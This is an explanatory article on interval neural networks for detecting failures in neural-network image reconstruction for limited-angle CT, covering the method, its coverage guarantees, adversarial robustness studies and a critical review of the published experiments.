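# Luis Oala's research on uncertainty and failure detection in image reconstruction

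## Why errors in learned image reconstruction are hard to see

In 2020 and 2021, Luis Oala, a machine learning researcher at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin, published a method for finding errors in medical images reconstructed by neural networks. His co-authors were Wojciech Samek, also of the Heinrich Hertz Institute, and Cosmas Heiß, Jan Macdonald, Maximilian März and Gitta Kutyniok, from the mathematics department of the Technical University of Berlin. Their method, the interval neural network, gives every pixel a lower and an upper bound and treats a wide gap as a sign that the pixel may be wrong. It is a form of uncertainty quantification, which measures how far to trust a network's predictions.

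### From X-ray measurements to an image

A computed tomography (CT) scanner sends X-rays through the body from many directions and measures how much of each ray the tissue absorbs. A computer then calculates the image from these readings. Mathematicians call such a task an inverse problem, and Oala, Heiß and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting failure modes in image reconstructions with interval neural network uncertainty*, write it as

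y = Ax + η.

Here x is the unknown image, y the list of measurements and η the noise in them. The matrix A describes the scanner. In CT, A is a discrete Radon transform, which sums the pixel values along each ray. In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), A is a Fourier transform, and the scanner records only part of its output. The problem is ill-posed when several images fit the same measurements, or when a tiny change in y corresponds to a large change in x.

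Limited-angle CT, in which some viewing directions are missing, is a severe case. It occurs in dental tomography and breast tomosynthesis, and the experiments of Oala and colleagues used a missing wedge of 30 degrees. The missing views affect some edges more than others. A ray that grazes the border of a bone reveals where the border is, because its reading changes abruptly if the ray moves slightly to one side. Rays that cross the border at an angle show no such jump. Wang and Zhong (2024), in *Robustness of data-driven approaches in limited angle tomography*, therefore call an edge "visible" if some measured ray runs tangent to it and "invisible" otherwise. Filtered back-projection, the standard non-learned formula for turning X-ray measurements into a CT image, loses the invisible edges and can add streaks at the limits of the measured range.

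The Fourier transform describes the loss precisely. It splits an image into wave patterns, each with its own direction and fineness. All the readings from one viewing direction determine the transform along a single line through the origin, so a missing wedge of directions leaves an empty wedge among the frequencies. Without noise, the missing part could in theory be recovered, because the transform of an object of finite size is analytic, which means it is smooth enough for the known part to determine the rest. Noise makes this recovery unreliable. No inequality bounds the error in the image by a constant times the error in the measurements, and even a very small disturbance can ruin the missing part.

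Oala and colleagues study a two-step reconstruction scheme. Filtered back-projection, written A†, turns the measurements y into a flawed first image z = A†y. A neural network Φ, the prediction network, then turns z into the final image Φ(z). For CT, the network is a variant of the U-Net, a common architecture for image-to-image tasks, and training minimises the squared difference ‖x − Φ(z)‖² over many examples with a known true image x. Macdonald, März and colleagues point out in *Interval Neural Networks as Instability Detectors for Image Reconstructions* (2020) that in limited-angle CT the network has to remove the streaks from z and also fill in missing edges. Because z contains little information about those edges, the network has to infer the rest from regularities in the training images.

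Wang and Zhong prove that training data can partly make up for missing measurements. They assume that the overall size of every image in a collection is at most N times the size of its part in a cone of frequencies slightly wider than the measured one (both in suitable norms). No image in the collection then has nearly all its content in the unmeasured directions, and the measurements stably determine the wider cone as well. The guaranteed gain is small, because the proof requires the cone to widen by less than 1/(256πN⁴) radians. For N = 1.2, the value Wang and Zhong measured on their own images, this is a small fraction of a degree. Their U-Net, trained on pictures of random ellipses, did much better in practice. With 60 to 100 of 180 degrees missing, it removed nearly all the streaks and restored some invisible edges. It failed on several thin ellipses whose edges were mostly invisible,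 and on disks, artifacts came back as the disks grew larger.

### Errors that look like anatomy

Streaks from filtered back-projection look like faults, but a network trained to output clean scans tends to output clean-looking scans even where it is wrong. Oala and colleagues warn that its errors "tend to 'blend in' well with the rest of the signal". For example, in *Some Investigations on Robustness of Deep Learning in Limited Angle Tomography* (2018), Huang, Würfl and colleagues added Poisson noise, the random fluctuation in photon counts that every real CT scan contains, to the input of a U-Net trained on noise-free data. The output appeared free of artifacts, yet it showed the patient's skin up to 1 cm away from its true position.

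Oala and colleagues test their method on three failure modes, meaning distinct ways in which a reconstruction goes wrong:

- Missing information: the measurements are too few or too noisy to determine the image, and the network fills the gap incorrectly.
- Adversarial perturbation: someone computes a barely visible change to the network's input so as to spoil its output.
- Atypical artifact: the input contains a structure of a kind that was absent from the training data.

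Macdonald and colleagues consider errors from unfamiliar structures particularly important in medicine, because pathological changes are typically rare in training data. Adversarial perturbations are less directly relevant to hospitals, where nobody normally manipulates the scanner, but they serve as a worst case.

### The evidence of instability

Huang and colleagues also tested such a worst case. They inserted a simulated lesion with a radius of 3 mm into a test scan and found a small perturbation that made the U-Net omit it. Retraining the network on noisy data removed much of its sensitivity to ordinary noise, but a perturbation could still erase the lesion.

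In the broader study, *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) tested six networks for MRI and CT. For each network, they used gradient ascent to search for a small change to the image that produced a large change in the reconstruction. They also added small visible details, such as playing-card symbols and letters, to see whether these survived, and varied the number of measurements. As a control, they ran established methods without neural networks on the same problems, to rule out that the problems themselves caused the instability.

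The networks failed in different ways. Deep MRI, a network for heart MRI, preserved the added symbols perfectly but produced a wrong, believable image after a change invisible to the eye. A CT network trained only on ellipses lost every added detail. Both CT networks produced worse images when given more measurements than in training. Antun and colleagues found this paradoxical, because stable and accurate methods exist for such problems. Image reconstruction has no equivalent of the boundary between "cat" and "fire truck" in classification, which a tiny change can always push an image across.

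In the 2019 preprint, Antun, Renna and colleagues cautioned that six networks were too few to settle how general the effect was, and that the harmful perturbations might be rare. The journal version, *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs of AI* (2020), went further, describing instabilities as "not necessarily rare events" and difficult to remedy. The new evidence on rarity came from an experiment in which they took a perturbation that had already caused an artifact in Deep MRI's reconstruction and added random noise a quarter of its size. The artifact remained, so a region of harmful inputs surrounds the one that the algorithm found. Such a region can still be extremely improbable, and Antun and colleagues gave no figure for its probability.

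Macdonald and colleagues started from these findings and from a theoretical paper by Gottschling and others, which they summarize as treating instability as an unavoidable consequence of outperforming classical methods. They drew from it the practical premise that "if instabilities occur, we want to be able to detect them". A detector is useful even if only some networks fail some of the time, as long as the failures are hard to see.

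### A later study with the opposite result

In November 2020, Genzel, Macdonald and März published evidence against the general claim in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*. Macdonald and März also helped develop interval networks. The three trained more than 25 networks and attacked each by searching for the measurement error, within a fixed noise level, that most damaged the reconstruction. They attacked total-variation minimization in the same way. This classical method looks for the image with the least total change between neighbouring pixels that still fits the measurements, and it has proofs of robustness under suitable assumptions. Antun and colleagues had tested classical methods only on perturbations designed against networks.

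Genzel and colleagues tested networks on problems ranging from one-dimensional signals and handwritten digits to simulated CT and MRI and real knee scans. In every case, they found the networks at least as robust to adversarial noise as total-variation minimization, a classical method. At the highest noise levels, some networks produced false ellipses. But total-variation minimization produced the same ellipses from the same perturbed MRI measurements, so the attack had in effect added real features to the data.

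Genzel and colleagues traced much of the instability to training on noiseless measurements. On the digits, a network trained this way broke down at about 15% adversarial noise, and adding random noise during training prevented the breakdown. They suspected the same cause behind the results of Antun and colleagues, whose networks seemed to them to have been trained without noise. This cannot be the full explanation, because Antun and colleagues describe one of their unstable networks, AUTOMAP, as trained on measurements with added white noise, and the U-Net of Huang and colleagues stayed vulnerable after retraining.

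The result also mostly does not apply to limited-angle CT. Genzel and colleagues tested CT with 60 views and no missing wedge, and they note that in the limited-angle case certain parts of the image provably cannot be recovered robustly. They add that their error measure can miss the kind of small details that matter in a diagnosis, and that they do not claim every network is stable. Their finding is still relevant to the interval-network experiments, because Macdonald and colleagues simulated their CT data without noise, a practice that Genzel and colleagues later blamed for instability. A change in training might therefore have removed some of the prediction network's adversarial weakness, but not the errors caused by missing angles.

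Later work supports parts of both positions. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) argues that deep learning appears unable to produce solutions that are both stable and highly accurate, even in linear problems, but shows that networks can be very robust relative to the noise level when the noise is high. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Low dose CT Recovery*, Gandikota, Chandramouli and colleagues (2023) compared deep networks with classical methods and found the networks more susceptible to untargeted attacks, which aim to cause any large error rather than a specific one. This held even for networks designed to keep the image consistent with the measurements. The result conflicts with that of Genzel and colleagues on CT from few or weak measurements, where the two studies overlap most. A network's stability seems to depend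 on its training data, the noise and which measurements are missing, none of which a user can check from the finished image alone.

### Two existing ways to score uncertainty

Oala and colleagues compared interval networks with two earlier methods that also give each pixel an uncertainty score. One of these, Monte Carlo dropout, builds on dropout, a training technique that switches off random units of a network. The method keeps dropout on after training, sends the same input through the network T times and uses the standard deviation of the T outputs at each pixel as the score. *Interval Neural Networks* (Oala, Heiss and colleagues, 2020) gives the total computation as T × K operations, where K is the number of operations in one pass. The method's inventors recommend at least ten passes, and the 2021 article used 128 for CT. Monte Carlo dropout can be applied post hoc, to a network that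 is already trained, provided the network has dropout layers.

ProbOut doubles the number of outputs, so that the network produces a mean and a variance for each pixel. During training it minimises

Σ ‖(x − Φ_mean(z)) / √Φ_var(z)‖² + ‖log Φ_var(z)‖₁.

A large predicted variance reduces the weight of an error in the first term, while the second term stops the network from predicting a large variance everywhere. The score is the square root of the variance. ProbOut needs the least computation of the methods in use, since it takes only one pass with a slightly larger final layer. But it can't be applied to an already trained network, because its mean output replaces the original reconstruction, so a new network has to be trained. Interval networks need about two passes and leave the trained network unchanged.

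### The publications

The first two papers appeared as preprints in March 2020. Oala, Heiß, Macdonald, März, Samek and Kutyniok introduced the method in *Interval Neural Networks*, with Oala and Heiß as equal contributors. Macdonald, März, Oala and Samek wrote the paper on detecting instabilities, with the first three sharing equal credit. Oala's *Detecting Failure Modes in Image Reconstructions with Interval Neural Network Uncertainty* (2020) was then a spotlight talk at the workshop on uncertainty and robustness at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

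The paper by Macdonald, März, Oala and Samek won the award for best scientific contribution at BVM, a German conference on medical image processing, on 9 March 2021. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute where Samek was a fellow, reported the award in its announcement *Making the use of AI systems safe* (2021). The journal article, by the same six people as the first preprint, followed on 4 September 2021.

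## How an interval network is built and what its bounds guarantee

An interval network starts as a copy of the trained prediction network Φ, with every weight and bias replaced by a range. Both ends of each range initially equal the original value, so the copy outputs the same image as Φ, with an interval of zero width at every pixel. A second round of training moves the ends apart while keeping the original value between them. Oala and colleagues adapted interval weights from Z. A. Garczarczyk, who used them in 2000 to fit functions whose values are intervals. In the new version, the training targets are ordinary images, and the ranges represent uncertainty about a network that has already been trained.

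### How ranges pass through the network

A unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a bias, and usually applies an activation function. The common activation function ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Take a unit with inputs 2 and 1, weights 1 and −0.5, and a bias of 0.1. It computes

1 · 2 − 0.5 · 1 + 0.1 = 1.6.

Now let the weights range over [0.9, 1.2] and [−0.6, −0.4], and the bias over [0, 0.2]. Both inputs are positive, so the smallest result comes from the lower end of every range and the largest from the upper end:

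0.9 · 2 − 0.6 · 1 + 0 = 1.2

1.2 · 2 − 0.4 · 1 + 0.2 = 2.2

The output is the interval [1.2, 2.2], which contains the original 1.6.

Units in later layers receive intervals as inputs, and there the sign of a weight decides which end of the input counts. A weight in [−1.1, −0.9] turns [1.2, 2.2] into [−2.42, −1.08], because the most negative product combines the most negative weight with the largest input. For a whole layer with non-negative inputs between z̲ and z̄, Oala and colleagues give the new bounds as

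upper: ReLU( max{W̄, 0} z̄ + min{W̄, 0} z̲ + b̄ )

lower: ReLU( max{W̲, 0} z̲ + min{W̲, 0} z̄ + b̲ ),

where W stands for the weights and b for the biases. A line above a letter marks the upper end of a range, a line below it the lower end.

The last layer produces two images, a lower bound Φ̲(z) and an upper bound Φ̄(z). The uncertainty score is their difference, u(z) = Φ̄(z) − Φ̲(z). Since the original weights always lie inside their ranges, the original reconstruction Φ(z) lies between the two bounds for every input. The true image x may lie outside the bounds. Wherever it lies between them, the reconstruction error cannot exceed the width of the interval, which is why the width is used as the score.

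Running the interval network takes about as much computation as two passes through the prediction network if the computer skips zeros. Each nonzero weight is in either the positive or the negative part of a weight matrix, so multiplying by both parts takes as much computation as multiplying by the whole matrix once. A program that also multiplies the zeros needs four full matrix products per layer.

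### Training the ranges

The training examples are pairs (zᵢ, xᵢ) of a flawed first image and the true image, as for the prediction network. Training minimises the sum over all examples of

‖max{xᵢ − Φ̄(zᵢ), 0}‖² + ‖max{Φ̲(zᵢ) − xᵢ, 0}‖² + β ‖Φ̄(zᵢ) − Φ̲(zᵢ)‖₁,

subject to W̲ ≤ W ≤ W̄ and b̲ ≤ b ≤ b̄ in every layer. A pixel whose true value lies inside its interval adds nothing to the first two terms. If the true value lies outside, the pixel adds its squared distance to the nearest bound. These two terms alone would let the intervals grow until they covered everything, so the third term charges β for each unit of width. Oala and colleagues chose a linear charge over a quadratic one because it makes the intervals more willing to include outliers.

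The tightness parameter β controls the trade-off between missed targets and wide intervals. The developers' rule of thumb is to set β close to the prediction network's mean absolute error. Their own CT experiment seems to depart from this rule, since it used β = 0.0001 with a network whose mean squared error was 0.00074. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the limits on the network's input suggest, the mean absolute error is at least as large as the mean squared error, because squaring shrinks any number between 0 and 1. In that case, β was at least seven times smaller than recommended, which favours wide intervals.

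Intervals also tend to widen as they pass through the network. Each unit adds up the widths of its inputs, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight, so positive and negative weights do not cancel. If the absolute values of the weights add up to 2 in every unit, the width doubles with each layer and grows about a thousandfold over ten layers, except where ReLU cuts it off. According to *Exploration of Interval Neural Networks for Handling Uncertainty*, researchers have rarely used interval arithmetic to measure uncertainty in networks, partly because of concern that intervals become uninformative in this way.

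Oala and colleagues suggest keeping the intervals manageable by using a small learning rate or by using ranges only in the last several layers. For CT they did both, with ranges only in the last twelve layers and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, compared with 7.5 · 10⁻⁵ for the prediction network. The earlier layers then stay fixed, however, so an input they process poorly can affect the score only through the values they pass to the last twelve.

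### Valid bounds that are wider than necessary

The 2021 article by Oala and colleagues describes the intervals as "exact upper and lower bounds" for the values the prediction can take when the weights vary within their ranges. This description is correct for a single unit such as the one above, but generally false for a network with several layers.

The interval computed for a network's output always contains the true range, but it can be much wider because interval arithmetic treats repeated occurrences of the same value as if they could differ. For example, if a hidden value h lies in [1, 2], the difference h − h is always zero, but interval arithmetic computes it as [1 − 2, 2 − 1] = [−1, 1]. *Neural network model for imprecise regression* (2022) calls this the dependency problem and adapts its training algorithms to eliminate it. The problem arises in a network whenever one unit feeds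 two others and a later unit subtracts one of their outputs from the other. It also arises in convolutional networks because they use the same weights at every position in the image, whereas interval arithmetic lets a weight take a different value at each position.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, show how much information interval arithmetic can lose. They study networks with ordinary weights and ranges only in the input, where the aim is to prove that small changes to the input cannot alter a classification. In a small example, their network classifies the input ranges [−3, −1], [−1, 1] and [1, 3] robustly, but interval arithmetic returns the same output range, [−1, 1], for all three. They also prove that interval arithmetic cannot confirm complete robustness for any ReLU network, even on a data set of three points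 on a line. Completely robust networks for such data exist, so the limitation comes from interval arithmetic.

Calculating the exact output range instead of using interval arithmetic is impractical. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) shows that even approximating a network's true output range over a box of inputs is computationally hard in general. Ranges in the weights do not make the problem easier, since a range in a first-layer bias can have the same effect as a range in the input.

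The overestimate is less harmful for an uncertainty score than for a proof of robustness, because training uses the computed widths, inflation included. If the arithmetic makes an interval too wide, the penalty β shrinks the weight ranges until the final interval suits the data. The widths are harder to interpret, though, because a wide interval does not show that slightly different weights would have produced a different image. The inflation may also vary from pixel to pixel, which would add a pattern unrelated to errors to the uncertainty map.

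### The coverage bound

The developers also derive a guarantee about the true image that does not depend on the bounds being exact. The overshoot is the distance by which a true pixel value exceeds its upper bound, or zero if the value lies below the bound. Raising the upper bound by a tiny amount ε adds βε to the penalty and reduces the squared overshoot by about 2ε times the overshoot. At the optimum these effects balance on average, so the mean overshoot is β/2. By the same argument, the mean distance by which true values fall below the lower bound is also β/2, again counting values within the bound as zero.

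Markov's inequality turns this mean into a probability. It states that a non-negative quantity with mean m reaches a value t with probability at most m/t. With m = β/2 and t = λβ, the chance that a true value lies λβ or more above its upper bound is at most 1/(2λ), and the chance for the lower bound is the same. Hence

P( Φ̲(z) − λβ < x < Φ̄(z) + λβ ) ≥ 1 − 1/λ

for every λ > 0. In the CT experiment β was 0.0001. With λ = 10, intervals widened by 0.001 on each side contain the true value with a probability of at least 90%. With λ = 100, a margin of 0.01 gives 99%.

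The published proof sets the derivative of the loss to zero but omits the constraint that the interval must contain the original prediction. This omission is harmless because when a bound equals the prediction, it cannot tighten any further and the mean overshoot is at most β/2.

The formula gives no guarantee for the unwidened intervals, since the guaranteed probability has already dropped to zero at λ = 1. A tighter proof would not supply one, as an example shows. Take a pixel with a true value of 0.5 and a prediction of 0.4, and a network flexible enough to place each bound freely. The loss is lowest with the upper bound at 0.49995, because the last β/2 of width would add more to the loss than it removed. The true value then lies just outside its interval. The same could happen at every pixel, so coverage could be 0% without violating the guarantee.

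In Oala and colleagues' deconvolution experiment on blurred one-dimensional signals, 89% of the true values fell inside the unwidened intervals. In CT, 76 ± 6% did over four training runs, which leaves about 63,000 of an image's 262,144 pixels outside. These figures neither confirm nor refute the bound, because testing it directly would require widening the intervals by λβ and counting again. In theory, the distances by which true values fall above or below their intervals average β over all pixels at the optimum, so the 24% of CT pixels outside would miss by only about 0.0004 on average. A much larger distance on the test images would mean that training had stopped early or that the test patient differed from the training patients.

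### What the guarantee requires

The derivation assumes that the gradient of the loss is zero on average over the whole data distribution. In the CT experiment, training ran for about 5,000 steps (15 epochs on 2,036 images in batches of six). The optimiser, Adam, typically moves a parameter by no more than the learning rate in each step, and the rate was 10⁻⁶. Each end of a parameter's range could move only about 0.005 from its starting point, which may be too little for the loss to converge. Conformal calibration, which sets the margin by counting misses on fresh data, does not require the loss to have converged.

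The developers point out that the guarantee also requires new images to resemble the training images, which came from eight patients. Adversarial perturbations and atypical artifacts break this condition by design, so the guarantee can at most cover errors from missing information. Only experiments can show whether the score rises for the other two failure modes.

Both papers describe what the probability refers to differently from the proof. The 2020 paper's main text states the bound for each individual input, but its appendix proves it only as an average over inputs, so the true value can fall outside the interval far more often for some images than for others. A second result in the appendix limits this imbalance. For at least a share 1 − 1/(λα) of all inputs, the true value lies inside the widened interval with a probability of at least 1 − α. For example, λ = 100 and α = 0.1 give 90%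 coverage for at least 90% of the inputs. This requires a margin of 0.01, ten times the margin that gave 90% coverage on average.

A similar question arises for pixels. The 2021 article by Oala and colleagues states the bound for any single component of the image, that is, for each pixel position. To balance overshoot against β at one position, training needs a way to move the upper bound at that position alone. The upper end of the last layer's bias can shift the bounds for all inputs at once, but a convolutional layer normally has one such bias for the entire image. If no activation function follows, a zero derivative then fixes the overshoot only as an average over all inputs and all pixels together:

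average of max{x − Φ̄(z), 0} = β/2.

So for a convolutional network, the argument covers a randomly chosen pixel in a randomly chosen image. Extending it to each pixel position would require a separate bias for each pixel, or a network flexible enough to imitate one. The difference matters in medicine because, even with 90% coverage on average, a CT image of 512 × 512 pixels can have about 26,000 pixels whose true values fall outside their intervals. Those pixels could all lie along the edges that the scanner did not capture, while an easily reconstructed dark background keeps the average high.

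Averaging also weakens the developers' most useful conclusion, that a pixel with a low score is very probably correct up to a small error. This does not follow from an average bound. If 10% of all pixels are misses and 20% have low scores, up to half of the low-score pixels could be misses. The conclusion would follow if the bound held for each input and each pixel, because the score depends only on these.

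### A theorem about computing the optimal networks

A later theorem shows that a computer cannot always find the interval networks that minimise the loss when the training data contain rounding errors. For some classes of training sets, every algorithm fails on at least one set in the class, and its result stays a fixed distance away from the optimal networks. This is true even if the algorithm can read the data to any number of digits, and random choices do not raise its chance of success above one half in the worst case. The theorem holds for measurements without noise, even if the prediction network already fits the training data as well as possible.

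The proof relies on the information that a scanner loses. If several images produce the same measurements, there is a nonzero image v whose measurement is zero (Av = 0). If the training set contains both v and the empty image, which also has measurement zero, the optimal interval for that measurement must be wide, because it has to nearly span the gap between the two images.

Adding a faint trace of a visible pattern to v makes its measurement differ from 0 by an arbitrarily small amount. A sufficiently flexible network can then learn both images perfectly, so the optimal intervals have zero width and the correct uncertainty score for the measurement 0 jumps from large to zero. A program that reads a limited number of digits cannot tell the two training sets apart, so whichever score it computes is wrong for one of them. It may report no uncertainty where there is a great deal, or severe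 uncertainty where the optimum has none. Because of this jump, an attacker could also alter the optimal interval networks by changing the training data very slightly.

This worst-case result concerns training sets built for the purpose, not the CT experiments, and it doesn't estimate how often the problem occurs in practice. It also applies to a simplified version of the method, in which the bounds must enclose the prediction but need not come from ranges around the prediction network's weights. "Optimal" here means optimal on the training set. In the second case above, the optimal networks memorise two very different images with almost identical measurements and assign no uncertainty to either. Real measurements contain noise, so a wide interval would be more useful in both cases.

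In limited-angle CT, very different edges can produce almost the same measurements, as the proof requires. But the theorem does not invalidate the coverage bound, because the bound requires only that the gradient vanish, and training can reach such a point without finding the optimal networks.

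## How well the uncertainty maps located errors

The developers tested interval networks on synthetic signals, photographs and CT scans, and compared them with Monte Carlo dropout and ProbOut. They scored most tests by the Pearson correlation between two images, such as the uncertainty map and the map of actual errors. The correlation is 1 if one image is an exact increasing linear function of the other, and near 0 if they have no linear relation.

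### Noise in synthetic signals

The simplest test used signals of 512 values. Each signal was constant except for jumps of random height at random positions. Oala and colleagues blurred the signals by damping their high frequencies, so that one halfway up the frequency range kept about 0.4% of its strength. They trained a network with ten convolutional layers to undo the blur on 1,600 pairs of blurred and original signals, and used another 200 pairs for validation and 200 for testing.

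The developers then added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise, first to the measurements alone and then to the target signals as well. The scores of the interval network and ProbOut rose with the noise, while Monte Carlo dropout failed to capture it. The network cannot predict most of the target noise because the blur removes it from the measurements. Training on squared error therefore leads the network to output the average signal, which changes little from one dropout pass to the next. Dropout measures only these changes, so its score stays low even though the targets scatter widely around the prediction. Interval training widens the bounds to include the noisy targets, and according to Oala and colleagues, the bias ranges in the last layer are enough to do this.

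ProbOut's score rose less than the interval network's, at least partly because ProbOut reports one standard deviation, while the interval network reports the full width of an interval that extends to both sides of the prediction. If the targets scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.05, ProbOut's ideal score is 0.05. With β = 0.002, the value used in this test, the interval network's loss is lowest when each bound lies about 0.083 from the prediction. Its score for the same noise is then about 0.166, more than three times ProbOut's.

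### The direction of the error

An interval can extend further on one side of the prediction than on the other. If the network predicts 0.40 and the interval is [0.38, 0.48], the upper part is four times as long as the lower. The developers argue that the true value is more likely to be above 0.40, because training penalises both bounds equally and so tends to centre the interval on the true values. Dropout and ProbOut give symmetric scores, which don't indicate the direction of the error.

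To test this, the developers counted how often the true value was on the longer side. In the deconvolution test it was there 62% to 75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In CT the share rose from 57% to 72% as they restricted the count to increasingly lopsided intervals, which also left fewer pixels. The true value was therefore usually on the longer side, but even for the most lopsided CT intervals this was wrong for more than a quarter of the pixels.

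The argument also fails for some kinds of error. Suppose a pixel is 0.01 darker than predicted in nine images out of ten and 0.09 brighter in the tenth. The prediction is correct on average, as it should be after training on squared error. With β = 0.0001, the best interval extends about 0.09 upwards and 0.01 downwards, so its longer side points away from the true value in nine images out of ten. A rare bright structure, such as a small calcification, could produce this pattern.

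### The tests on CT scans and photographs

The CT images were 2,580 slices from ten patients, taken from the Low Dose CT Grand Challenge, a public competition of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. Eight patients supplied the training slices, one the validation slices, and one the 330 test slices. The scans are real, but the developers simulated the limited-angle measurements. They added no noise so that the effect of the missing wedge, which appears mainly at vertical edges, would be easy to see.

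For ordinary errors, they correlated the uncertainty score with the absolute reconstruction error |x − Φ(z)| and divided the result by the image's mean squared error.

To test adversarial perturbations, Oala and his colleagues searched for an altered input that made the network output a chosen wrong image. The wrong image was the normal reconstruction with 1.5 times the mean value subtracted inside a random square of 50 × 50 pixels. They then correlated the change in the uncertainty map with the change in the reconstruction. The attack altered the filtered back-projection z directly, so the altered input may not correspond to any possible scanner reading. They concede that it is arguable whether such an attack is realistic.

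To test how well the maps located atypical artifacts, Oala and his colleagues inserted the silhouette of a peace dove at a random place in each test image and recomputed the measurements and z. They then correlated the change in the uncertainty map with a mask of the altered region.

Macdonald and colleagues also ran the last two tests on noisy photographs. Their network had 17 convolutional layers and removed Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 25 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The adversarial attack made the network leave noise in a square of 50 × 50 pixels. For the atypical artifact, they replaced the Gaussian noise in one half of each image with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white.

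The table gives the average results, with the standard deviation between training runs.

| Test | Interval network | Monte Carlo dropout | ProbOut |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT, adversarial perturbation (correlation) | 0.56 ± 0.05 | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.12 |
| CT, inserted dove (correlation) | 0.52 ± 0.03 | 0.26 ± 0.01 | 0.34 ± 0.04 |
| Photographs, adversarial perturbation (correlation) | 0.77 ± 0.008 | 0.20 ± 0.001 | 0.81 ± 0.002 |
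| Photographs, changed noise (correlation) | 0.69 ± 0.006 | 0.44 ± 0.02 | 0.44 ± 0.01 |
| CT, ordinary error (correlation divided by squared error) | 2211 ± 403 | 2170 ± 513 | 190 ± 28 |
| CT, mean squared error of the reconstruction | 0.00074 ± 0.000065 | 0.00074 ± 0.000065 | 0.0067 ± 0.002 |

The interval network had the highest correlation in three of the four tests of unusual inputs. It clearly led both other methods for the dove and for the changed noise. Under adversarial attack, ProbOut did slightly better on photographs, while the interval network led ProbOut by 0.08 in CT. That lead is about the size of its standard error, roughly 0.075 with three runs per method, so it could be due to chance. The spreads also understate the uncertainty because they come from retraining the networks and testing them on the same patient, and results for another patient could differ by more.

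### Ordinary errors

Ordinary errors matter most in daily use, because they occur in every limited-angle scan. For these errors, the results do not show that either interval networks or dropout did better, since the difference of 41 is about a tenth of either method's spread. In the first preprint's example image, both methods marked the region with the largest errors and a false edge. The interval network also highlighted other areas where the brightness varied strongly.

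ProbOut's score of 190 is far below these figures, largely because the score divides correlation by squared error, and the squared error of ProbOut's reconstructions was nine times as large. With the same correlations and one-ninth of the squared error, ProbOut would have scored about 1,700.

The developers divide by the squared error so that a poor network does not score highly just because its errors are large and easy to locate. The division also gives the most weight to the easiest images. A correlation of 0.4 on an image with a squared error of 0.0001 scores 4,000, while a correlation of 0.8 on an image with a squared error of 0.001 scores 800, even though an alarm matters more for the second image. The developers divide for each image before averaging, so multiplying the published score by the average squared error does not recover the average correlation. For the interval network,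 the product is about 1.6, but a correlation cannot exceed 1.

According to the abstract of the 2021 article, interval networks "improve the detection of all considered failure modes" compared with the other two methods. The CT results clearly support this claim for the inserted dove. For adversarial perturbations, they support an improvement over dropout but do not firmly support one over ProbOut. For ordinary errors, they do not support an improvement over dropout. The article's discussion of ordinary errors is more cautious and mentions only "slightly higher correlations".

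### Settings that differ between the papers

Several publications report the same results but describe different procedures. For the CT tests, Macdonald and colleagues list 16 dropout passes and use the variance of the outputs as the score. The 2021 article lists 128 passes and uses the standard deviation, yet its correlations for dropout are identical, including the spreads. Either difference would normally change a Pearson correlation. For ordinary errors, the first preprint reports four training runs, while the 2021 article and the workshop slides by Oala and colleagues report three, again with the same results.

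The descriptions of ProbOut also differ. According to the 2021 article, the developers trained it the same way as the prediction network. According to the first preprint, they started from the trained prediction network and continued for 400 epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷. If the preprint is right, this further training increased the reconstructions' squared error about ninefold, which suggests that better tuning could have made ProbOut a stronger competitor.

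The loss printed for ProbOut also contains the absolute value of the logarithm of the variance, whereas the usual formula has the plain logarithm. For errors smaller than 1, minimizing the printed version would set the variance to 1 at every pixel and make the uncertainty map uniform. ProbOut's correlation of 0.81 on photographs suggests that the software used the usual formula and that the printed one contains a mistake.

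The 2021 article refers readers to public code for the full settings. Only checking that code against the original results could establish which description is correct. The discrepancies alone do not show that any number is wrong or that they favoured one method.

### Change maps and the missing clean image

The adversarial and dove tests compare each uncertainty map with the map for the unaltered input, which a hospital does not have. Oala and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that the comparison isolates the uncertainty caused by the artifact, so they can test each method's response under controlled conditions. They add that in practice the map would show all sources of uncertainty together and so provide "a more comprehensive alarm system".

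The comparison is reasonable for studying how a score responds. But a radiologist using the map would have to distinguish the dove from all the edges that are uncertain in every scan, and the published correlations do not measure how well the map allows this. Correlating the complete map of the altered image with its actual errors would have come closer to measuring it.

The tests also use the absolute change in the score, so a fall in uncertainty counts as much as a rise. A map that showed less uncertainty inside the attacked square could therefore have a high correlation. The developers' example images do highlight the altered regions, but the numbers are not enough to confirm that this was typical.

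In the dove test, the mask marks where the input changed, whether or not the network reconstructed the dove correctly. A high correlation therefore shows that the uncertainty map responds to unfamiliar structures, and a response to a well-reconstructed dove would be a false alarm. Some of the correlation may also come from the networks' design. A convolutional network computes each output pixel mostly from nearby pixels, so many kinds of map would change mainly near an altered region. This doesn't guarantee a high correlation, since dropout scored only 0.26. Comparing the interval network with a simple baseline, such as an edge detector applied to z, would have shown how much it adds.

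Some missing structures leave almost no trace in the input. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) prove that a reconstruction method that outputs only realistic images consistent with the measurements can add a false detail or omit a real one only if that detail is almost invisible in the measurements. Because such a detail barely changes z, an interval network can flag the error only if similar places were often reconstructed wrongly during training. The dove was large and visible enough to alter the input, so it does not test this case.

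### Errors inside the body

An uncertainty map can correlate strongly with the error over a whole image merely because it distinguishes the patient from the surrounding air. The air is dark and easy to reconstruct, so both its error and its uncertainty are low.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *When Uncertainty Fails to Localize Error*, using other methods and another kind of CT, in which 25 X-ray views are spread sparsely over all directions. In 15 test volumes, they compared how points ranked by uncertainty with how they ranked by error. The rank correlation was about 0.85 for all three methods over the whole volume, but only 0.11 to 0.20 inside the scanned object. More than five grid points below the object's surface, one method still reached only about 0.2, so the drop was not confined to the surface.

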